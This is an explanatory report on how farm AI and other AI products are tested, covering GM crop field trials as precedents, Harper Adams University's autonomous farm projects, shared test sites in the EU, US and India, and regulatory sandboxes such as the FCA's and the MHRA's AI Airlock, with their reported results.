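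Earlier comparisons on small plots had suggested that the modified trait itself had very small or negligible ecological effects. Squire recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that he and the other researchers expected any harm to come from the crop and its weedkiller together. They therefore had to test the whole way of farming. They split each field in half, and the farmer grew a conventional variety in the usual way on one side and the GM variety according to the manufacturer's recommendations on the other.

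Splitting the fields removed most of the differences between farms, but weather and chance still caused a lot of variation. The researchers calculated that they needed 60 to 75 sites for each crop. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of fields, so an average over 64 fields varies about an eighth as much as a single field. They used 266 fields of beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape, according to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study of the data. They were testing the hypothesis that the GM crops would make no difference to farmland wildlife.

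The researchers published the results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003, and the effects differed by crop. *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (2003) reports that in GM beet and rape, the weight of late-season weeds and the number of seeds they shed were between a sixth and a third of those in the conventional halves. Afterwards, the soil held about 20% fewer weed seeds. In maize, however, late-season weeds weighed 82% more in the GM half and shed 87% more seed. Conventional maize growers were already using triazines, which killed weeds more thoroughly than the GM system did.

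The timing of the measurements also mattered. Shortly after sowing, the GM halves of the beet and rape fields had more weeds than the conventional halves, because farmers had not yet sprayed the GM halves. Someone who counted only then would have concluded that GM beet was good for weeds.

According to Squire, the changes in weeds also affected the animals that ate them and those animals' predators. These effects were small compared with the differences between crop species. The trial could not establish what farmers would do later. Supporters of the technology argued that farmers could compensate by changing other practices. Squire doubted that they would voluntarily, given how readily they had adopted winter cropping and stronger weedkillers.

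This suggests that a single test site, however many sensors it has, is not enough to measure an ecological effect of farm AI. It also shows the value of testing a technology the way farmers will use it. A fertiliser program might give sound advice but lead farmers to stop inspecting their soil, and only a test that includes farmers could reveal that.

The comparison has limits because a GM variety changes little from one season to the next. The British trial took three growing seasons for the spring crops, and a developer might replace a farm AI model several times in that period. After each update, the old results might no longer apply.

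The British trial also left GM oilseed rape seeds in the soil, where they could sprout years later. In mid-2003 the researchers advised the government that farmers who sowed ordinary rape two years after GM rape could not be sure of keeping GM plants below about 1% of the new crop. The government asked the farmers who had hosted the trial not to sow rape that year.

#### Bentgrass in Oregon

The second case was a much clearer failure of containment. In 2002, growers planted 162 hectares of GM creeping bentgrass, a golf course grass, near Madras, Oregon. The companies Scotts and Monsanto had made it resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate. The grass was still regulated, so growers could plant it only inside a control area of about 4,500 hectares, with set distances between it and related grasses.

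Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, looked for the resistance gene in the surrounding area. They collected seed from wild plants and from "sentinel" plants set out to catch pollen, grew it in a greenhouse, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate, and confirmed the gene in the survivors with protein and DNA tests. The gene had reached the offspring of 75 of 138 sentinel bentgrass plants and 29 of 69 wild relatives. Most of the gene flow occurred within 2 kilometres downwind, but the farthest affected sentinel plant was 21 kilometres away and the farthest affected wild plant 14, both more than the width of a 4,500-hectare square, which is less than 7 kilometres.

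The gene escaped in seed as well as pollen. In 2003, strong winds blew cut seed heads off the fields. The companies' growers destroyed the crop after that summer's harvest, and Scotts began removing escaped plants. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, tested seed from wild bentgrass that did not carry the gene. The share of seedlings that had acquired it through pollen fell from 2.73% in 2003 to 1.25% in 2004, 0.25% in 2005 and zero in 2006, though the decline is only approximate because they sampled different areas each year. But 62% of the established bentgrass plants they tested in the same area in 2006 carried the gene, so tracking pollen alone could have wrongly suggested that it was dying out.

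The escaped plants had been spreading mainly by seed. They had an advantage over ordinary bentgrass only where glyphosate was sprayed, but farmers and irrigation district staff sprayed it regularly along the canals, which killed competing plants. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith were still finding resistant plants in 2016, thirteen years after the fields were gone.

They point out that most studies of this kind take place in greenhouses or on plots too small to show how far genes travel. A larger trial shows this better, but by then the gene may be impossible to recall. This is a problem for staged testing on farms, because the stage that provides the missing evidence can also cause the harm.

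Most farm AI is easier to contain than bentgrass because machines such as autonomous tractors do not reproduce. A tractor can still cause harm outside the site, for instance by letting pesticide drift or spreading a plant disease on its wheels. Its software can also spread much faster than seed. A company can update every machine it has sold in one night, so controls on updates matter at least as much as the fence around the field.

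### Other ways to govern farm AI

*Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture* (Sparrow, Howard and Degeling, 2021) covers many of the same risks as Tzachor and colleagues but does not propose sandboxes. It relies instead on better design, government policy and public debate. For example, governments could support the collection of local data so that farmers need not depend on systems trained in the United States, Europe or China. Courts or regulators could settle who pays when an AI-controlled crop duster contaminates a neighbour's organic field. Public campaigns could teach farmers to protect their machines from hackers.

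Sparrow and colleagues think some risks are harder to address through design or policy, including the transfer of land to fewer and larger owners, the spread of monoculture, the effects of automated share trading on farming, and a habit of seeing nature only as data. They want the public to weigh these risks directly against the benefits, and to remain free to decide that AI should not be used for some purposes. A sandbox would contribute little to that decision, because testing whether a milking robot works doesn't establish whether people want dairy farms to run that way.

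Engineers have some influence over who owns the land, because a robot's size and abilities help determine whether it suits only large industrial farms or also small farms with many crops. Developers could test this in a digital sandbox by running the robot on a small plot with several crops, but only if someone had asked for the sandbox to include one.

More recent proposals put more weight on what happens after a product's release. *Adaptive Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture and Food Systems* (2026), a George Washington University paper, argues that problems in governing farm AI often arise after deployment, because a model may perform differently in another season, region or crop. It mainly recommends monitoring products throughout their life, building compliance checks into existing regulation, and setting technical standards. None of these depends on a sandbox, although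 the paper also draws lessons from financial technology, where regulators have used sandboxes for years. In a policy brief, CAST (2026), the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology, an American organisation, emphasises cybersecurity, human oversight and validation, which could be done in a sandbox.

Monitoring covers conditions that no tester anticipated, but only after a real crop has been exposed to them. For example, an irrigation model developed during a run of wet springs may fail in the first dry one. Monitoring would detect the failure after some plants had wilted, while a sandbox could detect it a year earlier if the testers thought to simulate a dry spring.

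## What have farm test sites built and found?

Harper Adams University, in the English county of Shropshire, ran one of the two sites that the 2022 proposal gave as examples. In October 2016 its engineers and the company Precision Decisions set out to grow a hectare of cereals without anyone driving a machine or walking in the crop. The project, called Hands Free Hectare, later grew into a 35-hectare farm. James Lowenberg-DeBoer, an economist at the university, says in Farm Contractor & Large Scale Farmer's *New research from Harper Adams shows that autonomous crop production is feasible* that, as far as he can tell, no other public-sector site has comparable data on a whole cycle of autonomous farming.

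### One flat field

The Hands Free Hectare team bought and converted ordinary farm machines. A small Iseki tractor sowed, sprayed and rolled the field, and a Sampo combine harvester more than 25 years old cut the crop. Open-source software and a drone autopilot steered them, according to Harper Adams University's *The Hands Free Hectare project* (2019). The agronomist, Kieran Walsh, had to work from samples and pictures instead of walking the field as he normally would. A robot drove to set points and scooped up the samples, and a drone collected ears of barley with a modified dog-poo scooper. The project cost less than £200,000.

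Farmers Weekly's *Autonomous machine harvests first robot-grown crop* (2017) describes a fenced-off crop that no human was allowed to enter. The fence was the main measure protecting people from the machines, but it also meant that the machines were never tested with people in the crop.

The Harper Adams machines follow a path that someone has planned beforehand, so the project tested less AI than its fame might suggest. In *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms*, Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues (2021) therefore call them "autonomous equipment" and keep the word "robot" for machines that make substantial decisions using AI. A tractor can follow a planned line to within a few centimetres without being able to recognise an obstacle, such as a dog, in its path.

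In September 2017 the combine harvested 4.5 tonnes of spring barley. The predicted yield was 5 tonnes, according to UKRI's *‘Hands-free’ crop harvested by robots in world-first trial*, so the harvest fell 10% short. The tractor left gaps when sowing, and the team measured these "drilling misses" at 2.82%. If yield fell in proportion, the gaps would account for about 0.14 tonnes of the missing half tonne. The rest might have come from the weather, the remote agronomy, grain lost at harvest or a prediction that was too high. A second hectare, sown the same week by a human driver, would have helped to separate these causes, as split fields did in Britain's trials of GM crops.

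In the second year, the team grew winter wheat and tried to make the tractor drive straighter. Heavy rain ruined the first attempt at sowing by making the tractor slip and lose its lines. Harper Adams University's *AHDB funding enables Hands Free Hectare return* reports that the engineers waited through ten days of bad weather before finishing. Even so, drilling misses fell from about 280 square metres of the one-hectare field to 35, or 0.35%. This is the project's clearest result, because the team measured the same thing on the same field in both years. The wheat yielded 6.5 tonnes, but comparing that with the barley would mean little because they are different crops.

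The tractor also got better at driving alongside the combine, which can save time by letting the combine empty its grain into a moving trailer. In the first year, the tractor's controls were too inaccurate for it to get close enough. In the second year, it stayed within 5 centimetres of its line, though a person still used a remote control to get it onto the line, according to Harper Adams University's *The Hands Free Hectare project completes second harvest* (2018). So "hands free" meant that nobody sat in the cab or entered the crop, but people still intervened from outside.

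The same account mentions a small test of whether the combine would work elsewhere. In June 2018 the team took it to Cereals, a farm show, and ran it outside the university's plot for the first time. The first demonstration did not go to plan, but the second went smoothly. The university does not explain what went wrong, which is a pity because other developers could learn from a failure at a new site.

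*Hands Free Hectare* (Franklin, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes how the engineers raised their chances of success by choosing a flat, rectangular field and using conventional seed, fertiliser and pesticide. This was sensible for a first attempt with two old machines and little money, but it means the two harvests are evidence only about flat, rectangular fields.

### Thirty-five hectares

In 2019 the team announced a successor, Hands Free Farm, which would have irregular fields, obstacles, undulating land and public paths. The team planned to use up to three small tractors and a second combine, and to have machines travel between fields, which was a new problem. On the original hectare, it had already begun to adapt the tractor to drive itself out of its shed, and planned a gate that would open for it.

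The farm reached 35 hectares. Its 2022 harvest is the best documented, because the team posted news of it almost daily and Harper Adams University collected the posts in *Hands Free Harvest 2022* (2022). Five hectares of wheat averaged about 9.5 tonnes per hectare. Two fields of spring barley averaged 4.03 tonnes per hectare and lost some yield where the crop had fallen flat.

Many of the recorded problems would have stopped a human driver too. The combine's main drive belt broke on the first day, 5 August, and the machine did not cut again until 11 August. Rain interrupted work in the first barley field so often that about 12 hectares took eight days, while 12.5 hectares in the next field took three days in warm, sunny weather. A test of the steering alone would have missed both delays, though they determined when the crop was harvested.

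The autonomous system had particular trouble with Poor's Land, a bean field the team called its trickiest because of obstacles and electromagnetic interference. Interference can disrupt radio links and satellite positioning, which the machines depended on to track their location. They finished the field by 15 September. The posts do not record how often somebody had to take over, there or anywhere else, or how the machines dealt with walkers on the public paths. A buyer would need this information to decide how many machines one person can safely watch.

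### What would such a farm cost?

Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues used the hectare to estimate whether this kind of farming would pay. They built a linear program, a standard method for finding the most profitable plan that a farm's resources allow. The program chooses how much of each activity to do, such as growing wheat and rapeseed in rotation with early planting. If X_j is the amount of activity j and c_j is its return per unit, the program maximises

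Π = Σ c_j X_j, subject to Σ a_ij X_j ≤ b_i for every resource i, with no X_j below zero

Here a_ij is the amount of resource i that one unit of activity j uses, and b_i is the amount available. Π is the gross margin, which is income minus costs such as seed and fertiliser. The resources include land, human labour, machine time and cash, month by month. The model accounts for rain through the number of days fit for fieldwork, which the researchers set at a level that farmers can expect in four years out of five.

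They ran the program for four farm sizes and four sets of machines, three of them conventional sets with human drivers. They then added the costs of machinery, buildings and the farmer's time. The table gives the estimated cost of producing a tonne of wheat, using the cheapest of the three conventional sets at each size.

| Land under crops | Conventional machines | Autonomous machines |
|---|---|---|
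| 59 hectares | £168 | £140 |
| 143 hectares | £150 | £125 |
| 256 hectares | £136 | £122 |
| 450 hectares | £131 | £118 |

The gap between the smallest and largest farms shrinks from £37 a tonne to £22. If the estimates are right, small machines that work long hours could help small farms compete with large ones, contrary to the fear, discussed in the previous section, that farm AI will help large farms take over small ones. On the smallest farm, though, a farmer using autonomous machines would earn about £3,500 a year less than one driving the same small tractor, but would spend 26 days a year on fieldwork instead of 79.

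The autonomous system saves money because its equipment costs less. On the largest farm, its three sets of equipment cost about £273,000, while the conventional set costs £723,500. The autonomous system needs more human work, at 197 days a year compared with 122 for the biggest conventional tractor, because small machines take up to five times as long to cover the same ground and people still have to haul the grain away.

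Those results depend on several assumptions that the field tests did not establish, starting with yield. The model assumes that every set of machines harvests 9.1 tonnes of wheat and 6 tonnes of barley per hectare, but the original hectare had produced 6.5 and 4.5. The larger farm later harvested more wheat per hectare than the model assumed, but a third less barley. The model also assumes that autonomous machines don't lower yields. Neither site grew a conventional crop alongside for comparison, so nobody can tell whether that is true.

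The model's autonomous tractors work 22 hours a day when the weather allows, with two hours for repairs, maintenance and refuelling. Dew limits the combine to ten hours a day. On the 284-hectare farm, with 256 hectares under crops, another eight hours of combining in August would be worth £1,378, so a breakdown like the six-day one in 2022 would be expensive.

The weakest assumption is probably that a person would need to supervise each machine for 10% of its time in the field, or about two hours in a 22-hour day. The researchers based this figure on experience at Harper Adams, in a fenced field closed to people. On land with a public footpath, the supervisor has more to watch for, and the law may require someone to be present throughout. When the study appeared, EU countries generally required on-site supervision of autonomous farm machines, as did California. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues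 found that their overall results held with on-site supervision for up to half the time. Full supervision removed much of the saving, and on a small farm it might then be cheaper to let the supervisor drive.

They also assumed that farmers could insure the machines for about the same price as conventional ones. The project did let outsiders examine such questions. The insurer NFU Mutual and Britain's Health and Safety Executive were among the organisations that visited or worked with the farm, according to Harper Adams University's *Hands Free Farm team marks six years of success* (2022). The project ended that year, and the university planned to use the site to grow crops in strips and study soil and insects.

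### Cassava photographs in Uganda

The proposal's other example, the AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda, is known for software that recognises cassava diseases in phone photographs. Researchers have often neglected this crop. Farmers took many of the training pictures in their own gardens, and crop specialists labelled them, so the software learned from the light, camera angles and damaged leaves of ordinary farms.

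A program that only diagnoses plant disease from photographs hardly needs isolation, because it cannot move or spray anything. It can still do harm if a grower believes a wrong diagnosis and pulls up healthy plants or keeps infected ones. Scoring it against labelled photographs is closer to a benchmark than to a sandbox, and the score can mislead if diseased plants are more common in the photographs than in real fields.

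Suppose a program correctly classifies 90% of diseased plants and 90% of healthy ones. In a test set of 1,000 photographs, half of them showing disease, it raises 500 alarms, of which 50 are false. In a garden where 50 of 1,000 plants are diseased, it raises 140 alarms, of which 95 are false. The program is equally accurate in both settings, but a grower who destroyed every plant it flagged in the garden would destroy mostly healthy ones. Testers can adjust for the difference in disease rates if they know how common the disease is. They would need a trial with growers to find out how growers respond to the warnings.

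### Europe's shared test sites

Few companies could afford to build a test site like the Hands Free Farm for each product, so the EU offers agrifoodTEF, a network of testing and experimentation facilities that companies can use free or at a reduced price. Its clients include small firms and start-ups. The European Commission's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* describes tests of safety, reliability and performance under controlled but realistic farm conditions.

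The Commission's article gives numbers for one result, the speed of AgroWizard, which uses computer vision to measure trees and help growers grade them. It processed up to 10,000 trees an hour, compared with a few hundred by hand. It also processed the images locally, so growers had less data to send elsewhere. A separate review of the tool's ethical and legal aspects involved 25 people from industry, research and government.

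Ten thousand trees an hour is almost three a second, which is impressive if the measurements are right. The article says the tool significantly reduces human error but gives no error rate. At full speed, a 1% error rate would mean 100 misgraded trees an hour. The article also doesn't say how many systems the network has tested or how many did badly, so readers cannot tell whether AgroWizard is typical.

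The network also helps with regulatory sandboxes. *D3.8*, a report by Hunninck, Andersson and colleagues on supervised sandboxes for the network, presents cases from Belgium, Spain, Sweden, Austria, Denmark, France and Poland. The cases include autonomous drones, virtual fences for livestock and AI for checking food quality. The network supplies test sites and expertise but has no legal authority of its own, so it cannot exempt a company from any rules.

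The agrifoodTEF network offers two separate services for drones. *Policy lab for innovative drone technologies in regulatory sandboxes* guides companies through the legal and technical steps of setting up a sandbox. *Testing and evaluation of innovative drone technologies in regulatory sandboxes* evaluates a drone's performance, safety and compliance. The separation is useful because a company may have its paperwork in order even if its drone can't hold its position in wind.

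Testing a virtual fence safely requires a physical fence as well. A typical virtual fence uses a collar on each animal, which plays a warning sound as the animal nears a line on a map and gives it a mild electric pulse if it keeps going. Because this system might fail during the test, testers need a physical fence further out to keep cattle off the road, just as an emergency stop should not run through the machine it stops. The physical fence must also be far enough from the virtual line for testers to notice an escape. If it is only one metre beyond the line, the cattle may be turning back because they can see it.

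### Plans in the United States and India

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) launched a National Proving Grounds Network on 7 April 2026 to test new farm technology, including AI. USDA's research service leads the network, and Grand Farm, a test site and technology organisation based in North Dakota, manages the programme (USDA, 2026). Public universities with agricultural programmes will do much of the testing. The announcement contains no test results.

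According to the department's questions and answers, the network will start with weeds. Computer vision will measure how much of a field the weeds cover before and after a machine treats it, and specialists will also rate the field by eye, as they traditionally have. The human ratings are worth keeping because a weeding robot and the program that grades it may both miss the same unusual weed if they were trained on similar pictures, and the robot's score would then be too high.

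USDA says it will certify the results and share them with farmers through online dashboards and field days. Companies may have to pay a small entry fee, which would help fund the tests. USDA also says companies may test unreleased products under non-disclosure terms. This could attract firms that would otherwise stay away. But it conflicts with the 2022 proposal that sandboxes share anonymous records of failures, and unreleased products are likely to have the most failures.

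The network's stated purpose is to help farmers decide what to buy and to speed up adoption, so it promises data on performance and economic return. A safety case would have to cover more. For example, a sprayer that killed 98% of weeds and saved its owner money would pass a test that measured only those two things, even if it let chemicals drift into a stream.

India's plans are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the government launched a white paper on AI sandboxes and a separate playbook for AI in farming, neither of which is a test site. The white paper, the World Economic Forum's *Shaping the AI Sandbox Ecosystem for the Intelligent Age* (2025), is a general framework for planning and governing sandboxes. Its designers consulted more than 20 experts and held a workshop with over a dozen start-ups, according to BCG's summary of the same title. The framework has four phases, beginning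 with objectives and ending with a sandbox whose outcomes are tracked. The farm playbook calls for pilots and testing before AI tools spread.

Upadhyay (2026), in *Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser launches AI playbooks*, lists adoption, productivity, lower costs, better access to credit and stronger sales among the outcomes the government will track. None of these directly measures bad advice or ruined crops.

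The state of Maharashtra has moved faster, with little isolation. In August 2026 its chief minister ordered a pilot of AI and "digital twin learning". The state will select 10,000 farmers, and the system will combine satellite, drone, sensor and weather data to give each of them individual advice. Prokerala's *Maharashtra to implement project on AI and 'Digital Twin Learning'* (2026) lists eight crops, including cotton, pigeon pea, turmeric and onion. According to Hindustan Times' *State to launch AI-based farming pilot project with 10,000 participants* (2026), the project builds on work in the town of Baramati, whose Agricultural Development Trust told officials about a successful sugarcane project there.

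This is a field trial, so farmers may lose onions if the watering advice is wrong. How much the state learns from the 10,000 farms will depend partly on whether it also follows similar farmers who do not get the advice. Without that comparison, it could credit the software for a good harvest that was due to rain.

The state has also offered money for smaller trials. Startup Grants India's *AI & AgriTech Innovation Center* describes grants of up to 20 million rupees for field-testing fairly mature products. Applications closed in December 2025.

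### Advice that farmers already use

Maharashtra's chatbot, Mahavistar AI, was already advising about 4 million farmers when the state announced its pilot for 10,000. The state's agriculture minister gave the 4 million figure in June 2026, according to IANS's *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech* (2026). A national chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, answers more than 8,000 questions a day in 11 languages, according to TelecomTalk's *Indian Government Deploys AI Technologies to Boost Farm Productivity and Support Farmers*. The government has since launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a service that farmers can speak to in their own languages. Its advice will take account of a farmer's location, crop, weather and land records, according to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*.

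These figures measure how much people use a chatbot, not how accurate its answers are. If Kisan e-Mitra answered 1% of its questions badly, about 80 people a day would get a bad answer, and the daily total would be the same.

A chatbot is one of the easiest farm systems to isolate. Testers could run it on last year's questions, have agronomists check the answers, and withhold them from farmers until they were good enough. The test would need to include spoken questions, regional dialects and questions that leave out something important. For example, if a grower asks how much fertiliser to use without naming the crop, the best reply is to ask which crop it is. Such a test would cost much less than testing autonomous tractors in a field. It would not show whether farmers can afford the recommended product or will follow the advice, so a supervised trial would still be needed afterwards.

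### Isolation, failures and missing farms

None of these sites is a sandbox in the strict computer-science sense. The original hectare came closest because it was fenced and people were banned from it, but the fence did not keep out rain and would not have stopped spray from drifting. Hands Free Farm gave up some of that protection for more realistic conditions. Maharashtra's pilot will put the software straight onto working farms, where the only limits are the number of participants and whatever supervision the state provides.

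Harper Adams has been more open about failure than most test sites. Kit Franklin, who led the project, said the team wanted to share "the bumps along the road", and it reported the slipping tractor, the broken belt and the flattened barley, though mostly as stories in press releases and social media posts. A developer elsewhere would learn more from a log of every time a person took over, with the cause and the number of hours since the last takeover. Neither the Commission's article on agrifoodTEF nor the American announcement includes anything similar.

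The best measurements also come from a narrow kind of farming. Hands Free Hectare and Hands Free Farm grew wheat, barley and beans on one English university's estate, using conventional chemicals and with engineers nearby. They provide little evidence about steep land, paddy fields or plots where several crops grow together. Maharashtra's pilot covers crops and farmers that these tests left out, but it is still recruiting participants and has no harvest results yet.

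## What have regulators' sandboxes in finance, medicine and other sectors produced?

Regulators' sandboxes have produced guidance, shared test data and some findings about particular AI systems, but very little evidence on whether the products that go through them become safer. Unlike the farm test sites, these sandboxes belong to bodies that can enforce the law and sometimes relax it.

In 2004, before the term "regulatory sandbox" was in use, the central bank of the Philippines let two telephone companies try out mobile money under relaxed rules. It had no regulations for such a service, so it watched the trials and published guidelines five years later. The modern version began in Britain. The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, proposed a scheme for finance based on clinical trials of medicines, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*,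 and the FCA started one in 2016. Clinical trials usually compare treated patients with a control group. Regulatory sandboxes are also supervised but mostly lack a control group, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### From application to exit report

A company usually applies by describing its product and the rule that causes it difficulty. In the AI Airlock, a sandbox run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), two staff members separately reviewed each application. They looked for new products that could help patients, raised a regulatory problem and were ready to test, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). They shortlisted nine of about 40 applicants and gave five a place. Each company then wrote a test plan with the MHRA, ran the tests and reported the results.

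EU law sets out a similar process. National authorities must answer an application within three months and may charge small firms only for exceptional costs (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*). The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan with a time limit. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. If the company asks, the authority also gives it written proof of what it successfully did in the sandbox, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

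The law behind each programme determines which rules the regulator may waive. The FCA can waive some of its own rules, as its 2015 plan described. EU data protection law does not let the French data protection authority grant waivers, so the authority calls its programme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox". It advises companies there on applying the law as it stands. The Airlock had little need for waivers because nobody used the products' outputs to treat patients during the tests.

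### The FCA's Digital Sandbox

The FCA had wanted the financial industry to build a virtual sandbox, but set one up itself with the City of London Corporation, which governs London's financial district. It ran two pilots. According to the OECD, the first, from October 2020 to February 2021, covered fraud, finance for small firms and support for vulnerable customers, and the second, a year later, covered sustainable finance. Participants got synthetic data, programming tools and access to mentors.

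Privacy law makes it hard for banks to share transaction data, so a small firm with a new way of detecting money laundering may have nothing to test it on. The FCA's *Research Note* describes a synthetic dataset meant to solve this, which imitates the statistical patterns of real records without including any real customer's data. The FCA made it with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and the companies Plenitude and Napier AI. They generated artificial records from real British retail banking data and added laundering scenarios based on schemes seen in financial markets.

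The team planted the money laundering in the synthetic data, so testers know where all of it is and can measure what share a detector catches. They can't do this with real bank records because nobody knows how much laundering went unnoticed. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the synthetic records were statistically similar to the originals, and the planted schemes varied in how hard they were to detect.

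However, the designers could plant only schemes they could describe, so a detector might find all 100 and still miss one that criminals invented recently. The law firm TLT's summary, *FCA synthetic data and anti money laundering project report*, therefore warns firms to keep testing on live operations as well.

The FCA later added more computing power. In June 2025 it announced a Supercharged Sandbox, in which the chipmaker Nvidia would help provide better data and technical expertise, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA announces launch of Supercharged Sandbox* (2025). The first group of firms used it from October 2025 to January 2026. For the second group, the FCA asked for AI agents that check compliance, deal with customers or make payments, according to *FCA Supercharged Sandbox AI agent governance*, by the software vendor Aveni.

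Testing seems to have changed some of the first group's products. NayaOne's *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* describes teams that redesigned their systems, narrowed what the systems would do, or made their agents less risky. NayaOne supplies the platform, so it has an interest in reporting that the platform helped. Still, these are the changes to hope for, and they are cheaper to make before a product has customers. A count of the redesigned and abandoned products would be better evidence.

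Firms in the Supercharged Sandbox did not use live systems, so they could not learn how customers would react. In April 2025, the FCA proposed a separate service, AI Live Testing, for firms that were ready to use AI in the market. Its pack for applicants presents live testing as the step after sandbox experiments (FCA, 2025). A firm could therefore find a payment agent's early mistakes using simulated money, and the FCA could still monitor the agent when it started to handle real money.

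### The AI Airlock pilot

The MHRA has published far more about the results of its pilot than the FCA has about the Supercharged Sandbox. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Four companies finished it, and a fifth dropped out when it became insolvent.

The Airlock has three test settings. A "virtual" test runs the product on a computer with real or synthetic data. A "real-world" test, a form of shadow mode, runs it where people would use it, such as in a hospital, but without using its outputs in patients' care. A "simulation" is a workshop in which regulators, doctors, engineers and others discuss invented scenarios, so a product can complete one without being run.

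AutoMedica's SmartGuideline uses a language model to answer medical questions. Such models sometimes hallucinate, or state invented facts. SmartGuideline first looks up relevant passages in Britain's official clinical guidelines and bases its answer on them. In a virtual test of 436 questions, it produced no hallucinations, while a baseline model produced 23.

This is good evidence that looking up the guidelines helps, because both systems faced the same questions. But SmartGuideline could still hallucinate. By the calculation used earlier for the orchard sprayer, no failures in 436 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, and real users may ask harder questions. The MHRA also warned that hallucinations may be rare in tests before release, and recommended monitoring afterwards.

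Philips Healthcare looked at how to check synthetic medical data. It used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports, then had people and another language model assess them. The two models might share blind spots, so the second could miss the first one's mistakes. The MHRA called this "circularity" and wanted more research before it gave guidance. The third company, OncoFlow, tried several ways of explaining an AI system's advice to cancer doctors, including confidence scores and traffic-light colours.

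In the pilot, Newton's Tree tested its dashboard for monitoring medical AI in use, which tracks measures such as how often staff agree with the AI. The company tried it in Leeds and Glasgow with AI systems that read chest X-rays. Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. The Glasgow readers may have developed automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it.

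The summary of the MHRA's report presents this as over-reliance at one hospital, but the chapter on the study is more cautious. The analysis was unfinished, and each site had only four readers, so one person could have caused the trend. Glasgow's four were all trainees, who sometimes worked at night, while Leeds had three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. Inexperience and tiredness could each explain the difference, and the study can't separate their effects. Rising agreement could also mean that the trainees were learning when the AI was right. The finding justifies a larger study, and a test on stored images without human readers would have missed it.

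### The Airlock's second phase

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products. The table is based on the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Product | What it does | What the MHRA wanted to learn | Tested beyond a workshop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes of medical consultations | When note-taking becomes medical advice | Yes |
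| Nu and Aegis | Chat and monitoring for weight loss | When wellness support becomes a medical device | No |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How to monitor and update a system in use | Yes |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How to monitor a product with few patients | No |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | How to detect poorer results on some skin tones | No |
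| PANProfiler Colorectal | Examines tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy to use | Yes |
| Octopath | Examines tissue slides for cancer | How to evaluate and retrain such systems | No |

Only three of the seven products went through virtual and real-world tests. For the other four, the main output was expert discussion of the company's evidence and plans.

TORTUS gave the clearest comparison between a closed virtual test and real use. It had two safety mechanisms: the Shell, which removes hallucinated content from the notes, and the Context Guardrail, which guards against instructions meant to trick the model. Both worked in the virtual test. In live use the Shell still worked, but the Context Guardrail had no significant effect because real users weren't trying to trick the system. It could still matter if someone attacked TORTUS.

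TORTUS also tended to produce content outside its intended scope, such as text that might amount to a diagnosis. About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of this without active guardrails, and 20% did with them. It is unclear how this drop fits with the Context Guardrail's lack of effect. The Shell may account for it, since the MHRA notes that hallucinations can take a product into diagnosis. A disclaimer would not have prevented the problem.

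The notes were otherwise accurate, with a precision of 0.989, which would usually mean that about 11 items in every 1,000 were wrong. Workshop participants worried that such accuracy would make doctors check less carefully, so the remaining errors would be harder to catch. The MHRA concluded that companies should not treat human review as a fixed safeguard and should monitor how it changes, for example by tracking how long people spend checking.

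Workshop discussions of Numan's weight-loss product showed a weakness in judging software by its description. Participants gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording when they discussed products in the abstract, but paid far more attention to what the product did once they saw concrete scenarios. A chatbot that gives general diet advice seemed harmless, but one that remembers a user's symptoms, explains their blood results and works alongside a clinic looked like a medical device, even though each feature carried little risk on its own.

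The AI product Octopath reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. An ordinary test, which scores AI against human experts, would count the extra cells as mistakes, but chemical staining suggested that many of them were real. Octopath's sensitivity was about 91%, meaning that it caught roughly nine cases in ten, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. A one-week test could therefore have overstated or understated its usual performance.

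Safe Summarisation, from the health service in England, dealt with updates. Its developers drew up what the MHRA calls a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes they might make, such as new prompts or a new underlying model, and what each version must achieve. The plan blocks any new version that hallucinates too often. When the second phase began, British law had no formal provision for such plans. While the MHRA was writing its report, the government published draft regulations that would allow them for products that need an outside assessor's approval, but not for the lowest-risk devices. The Airlock's work is consistent with this change, but the report does not claim that the work caused it.

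### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, but they were not on track to meet that deadline. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research note from April, cites an August 2025 count that found only one in operation, in Spain. Five countries were building theirs, four had declared that they would, and 16 had not announced plans. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write guidelines, which it published that December.

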